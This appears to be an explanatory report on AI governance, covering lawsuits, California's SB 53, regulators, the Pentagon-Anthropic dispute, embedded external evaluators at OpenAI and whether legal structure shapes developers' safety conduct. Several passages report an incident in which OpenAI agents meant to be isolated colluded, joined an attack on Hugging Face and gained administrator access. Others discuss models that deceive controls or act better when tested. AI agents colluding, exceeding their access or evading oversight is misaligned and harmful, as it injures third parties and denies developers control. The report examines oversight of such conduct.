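The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Musk's own conduct disqualified him. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that OpenAI had argued he tried to hire away its employees for a competing business. As a rival with a grievance, Musk was a poor representative of humanity, but few other people had both the standing and the money to bring the case.

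A short deadline for suing is a particular problem when a charity departs from its mission gradually. A donor who sues after the first small change can show little harm, but by the time the harm is obvious, the deadline for challenging the decisive step may have passed. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue people who hold charitable property, so the state could have brought a similar case when Musk no longer could. Instead it negotiated the agreements of October 2025. Since it accepted the restructuring, it would find it awkward to challenge the steps that led there.

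Most of what outsiders know about the 2023 board crisis, the SSC's two requested delays and Altman's stakes in OpenAI's suppliers comes from testimony and documents in Musk's lawsuit. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the House Oversight Committee has since opened an investigation and that ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. Although Musk lost, his lawsuit gave these officials, who have stronger powers than he does, evidence to work from.

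### The California attorney general

California's attorney general supervises OpenAI under charity law and the restructuring agreements, under SB 53, and under the general laws that protect the public. Only SB 53 and the general laws apply to Anthropic, because it is not a charity. Much of what happens to OpenAI when it breaks a promise therefore depends on one elected official's priorities.

In early September 2026 the attorney general's office announced that it was investigating the Hugging Face incident. The office can demand internal records and question people under oath, so it could find out who approved restarting the tests on 7 July and whether anyone had warned the SSC. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They also gained administrator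 access to some of OpenAI's own systems. An incident on that scale should have left plenty of records.

In November the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, calling the company a public nuisance and asking for an injunction and civil penalties. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the public shares, such as its safety. This approach lets the state focus on what OpenAI did and what it put at risk, without having to prove what directors had in mind, which is the hardest part of enforcing a mission.

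### Enforcing a developer's own promises

SB 53 does not set a safety standard for AI models. It requires the largest developers to:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of the risk assessments made under the framework
- report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days
- send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models

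A breach can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026, Forlini reports. Its main charge is that OpenAI has not published the risk ratings it promised in its Frontier Governance Framework.

OpenAI says it complies. It could argue that its assessments under the older Preparedness Framework cover the same risks, which is largely true for cybersecurity but not for loss of control. It may also have rated the models privately, but then it would have to explain why the ratings are missing from reports meant to summarise its assessments. The public evidence seems to favour the Midas Project's case, although no court has ruled on it.

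The fine alone would not deter a large developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity, or a warning to investors in a prospectus, would probably hurt OpenAI more than three maximum fines.

Another weakness of the law is that a developer can lower its legal risk by promising less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". OpenAI's legally enforceable framework is narrower than its voluntary one in several respects, which is consistent with this incentive. Developers must still publish their frameworks, so customers and lawmakers can see if a company promises almost nothing.

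The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. In the act as passed, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a realised catastrophe, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. The attack would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute each of those conditions. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that OpenAI wrote to California's governor after the attack to ask for a stronger law with shutdown controls and independent audits.

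Federal officials have used consumer law. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, for documents on their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. This power does not obviously cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers, but it could cover a developer that advertises safeguards it doesn't use, so here too the regulator's case would rest on the company's own statements.

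Most other investigations concern more familiar harms. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. New York's subpoena covered advertising, health data, the treatment of children and old people, and the company's models and internal policies. Officials have well-tested laws on these subjects, and many voters care about them. Regulators have the fewest tools for the risk that OpenAI and Anthropic exist to prevent, because no superintelligence has yet harmed anyone.

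### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also push a developer to be less careful. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

Anthropic challenged this in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

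The majority's reasoning could matter beyond this contract. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A military buyer has reason to worry about a supplier that could change a system during an operation. But a developer needs much the same ability to correct a model that turns out to be dangerous. If companies lose government contracts for keeping that ability, some developers will be tempted to give it up.

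The government has a serious argument that elected officials, not a company's managers, should decide how a country defends itself. Critics of AI companies also often complain that these companies hold too much unaccountable power. Even so, the dispute shows that a developer's limits can withstand its directors' financial interests and still fail because a powerful customer rejects them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC reviewed the company's own contract with the Pentagon.

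### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Outside groups have tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4, usually shortly before release, when a model is nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The tests also reveal little about whether a company monitors all its systems or how it responds to warnings, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

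The alternative is an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, carried out a short assessment of this kind, examining what OpenAI's agents had done. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

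OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of monitoring, is planned |
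| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

The evaluators OpenAI chose are credible groups with useful assignments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice and noted that OpenAI had made it voluntarily. But he thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

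Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access it receives is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

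Conversations with employees are restricted too. If someone OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

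Some of these limits are reasonable, because an assessor with full access could leak secrets worth billions, and a spy might try to get hired as one. The restriction on conversations is harder to justify so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over contact with an outside group. An employee with bad news now has to consider that the company may get involved before they can talk to an assessor.

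The choice of material matters as much as the amount. Suppose an assessor reads n transcripts of a model's work, picked at random, and finds no deception. If the model deceives in a fraction p of all cases, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the assessor cannot confidently rule out:

p ≈ 3/n.

If an assessor finds no deception in 10,000 transcripts, the true rate could still be about 0.03%, or 3,000 deceptions in ten million transcripts, and a single one might be serious. This estimate holds only for a random sample. If OpenAI selects the transcripts, even honestly, the assessor can say much less about the rest.

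Transluce has stronger rights in disputes. It can take a disagreement over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or directly to the SSC. The SSC will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The committee is not obliged to act on them, but receiving them may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because it gives the directors who can halt a release technical information that OpenAI's managers have not edited.

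Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such periods usually stop people from judging a company and then going straight to work for it, a move one of Anthropic's trustees made in August.

The public will see less than the SSC. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information from the reports, but it cannot ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack took place during internal testing, so this rule would hide results about the kind of work that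 has caused the most trouble so far. Both groups can, however, publicly explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, recommends a more demanding design. Evaluators would assess a developer continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and examine how the developer monitors its AI agents and what it permits them to do, as well as alignment. OpenAI's pilots are temporary, and the company can decline to renew them. An evaluator that wants to return therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if the company doesn't pay it.

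By early December, Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed its assignment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion about whether the models work against their users. Apollo could complain publicly because it had insisted in advance on the right to do so, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

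## Does the legal structure change what a developer does?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose unusual legal structures because their founders doubted that an ordinary company would put safety ahead of profit. Google DeepMind and xAI compete with them from inside ordinary corporations, although DeepMind's founders once sought special protections and xAI initially had one. Comparing the four is the most direct way to test whether the structures work.

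### Google DeepMind

When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they tried to protect its most dangerous work by contract. 9to5Google, summarising an investigation by the magazine *1843*, describes an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that the two companies signed in the year before the sale. The agreement barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind created. The companies did not say who was on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

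The arrangement resembled the OpenAI board's later power to declare AGI and had a similar weakness, because the ethics board's main power applied only once AGI existed. In the meantime, Google owned DeepMind, funded it and could choose its managers. After the sale, Google also controlled both parties to the contract, so it is hard to see who could have enforced it.

DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman later tried to make it independent of Google. They got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the plan, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) takes this account from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), the proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the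 kind nonprofits use. Google ended the talks in April 2021, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

Even if DeepMind had become independent, it might not have stayed that way. Microsoft has invested about 13 times as much in OpenAI as Hoffman pledged to DeepMind, so DeepMind would soon have needed outside investors, who might have asked for the same changes that OpenAI's investors did.

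Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. By 2025 the combined unit had two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed its projects, and the AGI Safety Council, under Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine developers, it is unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without its executives' agreement. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power, at least formally.

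Google DeepMind's safety policy therefore depends heavily on who runs the unit, and its leadership changed in August 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis handed over daily operations and became the unit's chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He told staff that the mission had not changed and that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that employees saw a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Hassabis had said earlier in the year that he would support a pause in frontier development if others joined in, but nothing in the unit's structure commits Kavukcuoglu to that view.

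An ordinary corporation does not have to maximise profit. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. They could back a costly delay much as Anthropic's founders could, but nobody outside the company could make them keep a promise to do so.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. Its stated purpose, to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", could apply to almost any company. But The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance every year and required xAI to publish a report on its public impact. Delaware requires only a report to shareholders every two years.

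xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was in court accusing OpenAI of abandoning its own mission. It made no announcement, and the change came to light the following year through state records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. In February 2026 xAI became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

Musk could drop xAI's status because no independent body had to consent. OpenAI Group, by contrast, would need the OpenAI Foundation's agreement to change its mission, and would have to notify California's attorney general first. In a lecture in *Corporate AI Law*, Gadinis (2026) describes a company's choice of legal form as a "governance signal", though xAI kept its original form for only about a year.

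It is harder to say whether xAI became less careful as a result. It began releasing its chatbot, Grok, only six months before it gave up the status, so there is little earlier conduct to compare. Its overall grade in the AI Safety Index fell from D to F in 2026, but that was two years later, and the company had changed owners in the meantime.

### The AI Now comparison

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal structures and missions of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct, to examine whether structure affects what the companies do. Maroussia Lévesque teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, and the AI Now Institute published her paper on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The three companies state similar aims. Google DeepMind's mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", is close to the purpose in Anthropic's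 certificate of incorporation. Their legal structures differ, and OpenAI's has changed twice. Lévesque concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

The evidence is strongest on the pressure to raise money. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. A developer in that position has to keep investors willing to pay for more computing power. OpenAI has faced the same pressure, and changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025 to attract capital.

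The word "any" is too strong, though. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted military use of its models, and OpenAI shelved a planned release over its own alignment tests. Both decisions may have made business sense, because they protected the companies' reputations with customers and staff. But if every costly decision counts as long-term self-interest, no decision could count against the conclusion.

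The choice of companies also favours the result. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic are three of the most successful AI developers, and a developer that regularly gave up revenue for its mission would probably have fallen too far behind to be included. MIRI and LawZero face no comparable commercial pressure, but they don't sell frontier models. The comparison can therefore show that legal structure has not freed a leading developer from commercial pressure, but it is much weaker evidence that structure makes no difference to how far or how soon a developer yields to that pressure.

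Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first. But *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which announces the report, also points to new opportunities for shareholder activism and to the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. For example, investors may be able to sue a listed company that misleads them about its safeguards. This would apply to Alphabet as well as Anthropic, so it does not depend on a special legal structure. However, it protects investors only from false statements, and they might have no grounds to sue a company that openly told them it was taking large risks with everyone else's safety.

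### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades developers about twice a year. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from published documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in each area against absolute standards. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades into a score, on a scale where A is 4.0 and F is 0.

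| Developer | Legal structure | Overall | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a charity | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed corporation | C (2.01) | C- | D |
| Meta | Listed corporation | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | D- (0.88) | F | F |
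| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a listed corporation | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | F (0.33) | F | F |

The grades are only weak evidence that structure matters. The two developers with special structures came first and second out of nine, which would happen one time in 36 if every ranking were equally likely. But four of the other companies are Chinese or French and work under different laws and expectations. Among the five American developers, the same result would happen by chance one time in ten.

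OpenAI scored only 0.27 more than Google DeepMind on the Index. Google DeepMind scored 1.36 more than xAI, the difference between a C and an F, although neither company has a special legal structure. Factors other than a special structure therefore affect scores much more than whatever separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind.

The grading method also accounts for part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lead, because a company's structure and mandate is one of the indicators under governance and accountability. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), the evidence sheet for that indicator, covers OpenAI's profit cap, stop-and-assist clause and restructuring. The experts could therefore reward a company for its structure even if the structure had not changed its conduct. Without the governance grades, the other five letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for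 OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta. The order stays the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind almost disappears.

The Index also rewards disclosure. The five companies that answered the questionnaire got credit for doing so, and they took the top five places. A secretive company may have good safeguards that the experts never learned about. Other scorecards have the same problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave OpenAI no point for empowering its trust and safety teams because it found no relevant mention of such teams.

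The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts disagreed by more than the 0.27 points that separate OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose staff helped lead the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. But her grades would have had to be extreme to move an average of seven very far.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely particular models behave in use. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The scores therefore mostly reflect what companies have written down and disclosed, which is the easiest part of safety for them to improve.

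### Why the causes are hard to separate

Even a perfect index would leave a problem of inference. Suppose a developer's caution B depends on its structure S (1 if special, 0 if ordinary), on how much its founders worry about AI, F, and on the competitive pressure it faces, R:

B = αS + βF − γR.

The aim is to find α, the effect of structure. Two rivals at the same moment face roughly the same race, so the difference between one with a special structure and one without is

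B₁ − B₀ = α + β(F₁ − F₀).

Worried founders are more likely to choose a special structure, which makes F₁ larger than F₀, so the comparison attributes the effect of the founders' views to the structure. Anthropic scored 0.65 more than Google DeepMind on the Index. If its founders' greater caution would have produced 0.5 of that gap under any legal structure, only 0.15 is due to the structure, but the actual split can't be determined from the grades. The race term has also dropped out of the equation, so comparing rivals cannot reveal how much competition matters, even if it matters more than anything else.

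Following one company over time reduces differences in founders, but the competition it faces also changes. OpenAI loosened its legal structure while competition intensified, and either change could explain why it became less cautious.

Treating legal structure as a yes-or-no factor is also crude. OpenAI's investors cannot replace the Foundation's directors, while others have always had a way to override Anthropic's trust. Governance Intelligence describes research arguing that such an override protects investors from serious harm but makes insulated directors less effective at pursuing safety. There are so few companies, each with a different structure, that it is almost impossible to estimate the effect of each feature separately.

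Two changes in August 2026 may eventually give better evidence. Google DeepMind changed its leader but kept its structure, so a marked shift in its safety policy would suggest that the people in charge matter. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, where some of the same people will work under a different legal form. Axios reported that Dean told the *New York Times* the new company "might make decisions that are not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". Discovery Loop will also be far smaller than Google and will have Google as an investor, so comparing the two will not isolate the effect of legal form.

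### The case that structure matters

People who know these companies well have worked hard to change their legal structures, which suggests that structure affects decisions. DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years for a new structure, which Google refused. OpenAI's investors made their funding conditional on changes to its structure. But these people may have cared mainly about money and autonomy, so their efforts are better evidence that structure affects who is in control than that it makes AI safer.

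Legal structure also determines whether outsiders can intervene. In April 2025, leading AI researchers and experts in law and finance, including three Nobel laureates, asked two attorneys general to block OpenAI's plans (Weiss, 2026). The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it, and they won 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. Nobody could have made a similar request when Google rejected DeepMind's bid for independence in 2021, because no public official had a duty to protect DeepMind's mission.

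A special structure can also ensure that someone outside management hears about a decision in time. Under the version of Anthropic's scaling policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the chief executive had to tell the board and the trust about a decision to release a model before going ahead. The trust could not veto the release, but it would know about it beforehand, whereas OpenAI's directors found out about ChatGPT from Twitter.

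In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused the military's terms while OpenAI accepted a contract. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* suggests that differences in governance may help to explain this. The timing weakens that explanation, because the standoff began early in 2026, before directors chosen by Anthropic's trust gained a board majority on 14 April. A simpler explanation is that Dario Amodei and the other founders, who already ran the company, made the decision. The structure may still have helped them by making it harder for investors to object.

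The best argument for legal structure is that its designers intended it for emergencies. Anthropic said from the start that its trust was for extreme events, and OpenAI's committee needs to halt only the rare model that managers wrongly want to release. A structure could make no visible difference for ten years and then prevent a catastrophe. Comparisons of ordinary conduct, including the AI Now report and the Index, would not show this. But people could defend a structure that did nothing the same way, so the argument is a stronger reason to test these powers before an emergency than to trust them.

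### The case that people and competition matter more

Developers with very different legal structures have changed their policies in the same direction at about the same time. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some of them now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute, the same four companies also dropped their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. A trust, a charity and two ordinary boards oversee these companies, and none prevented either change. Competition between the companies is a much simpler explanation than four separate failures of governance.

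OpenAI's structure had already failed to protect it from competitive pressure in 2022, when the profit cap and the charity's full control were still in place. OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT that November because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography, quotes his conclusion that after ChatGPT's success "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

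Anthropic had built its own chatbot but not released it. It had no working trust at the time, so the restraint came from the people in charge. Holding back achieved little because OpenAI's launch started the race anyway. Competition can therefore leave a careful founder as powerless as a careful board.

The public benefit form does little to change what a developer does. As Tech Policy Press notes, Delaware law lets the board of such a company choose profit over its public purpose, even if a nonprofit appointed the directors.

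*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks whether AI companies have been "solving for the wrong variable". Their special structures mostly protect directors from shareholders, who might sue them, campaign against them or vote them out. But in a private AI company, the greater threat to the mission may come from others, such as employees who can leave together and large technology companies that supply computing power. In 2023, employees and Microsoft defeated OpenAI's board without needing a shareholder vote.

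This is a strong objection to the structures that OpenAI and Anthropic chose, but a weaker one to legal structure in general. The staff's profit stakes and Microsoft's licences, which gave the revolt much of its force, both came from structural decisions that OpenAI could have made differently, though it would then have raised less money and hired fewer of the researchers it wanted.
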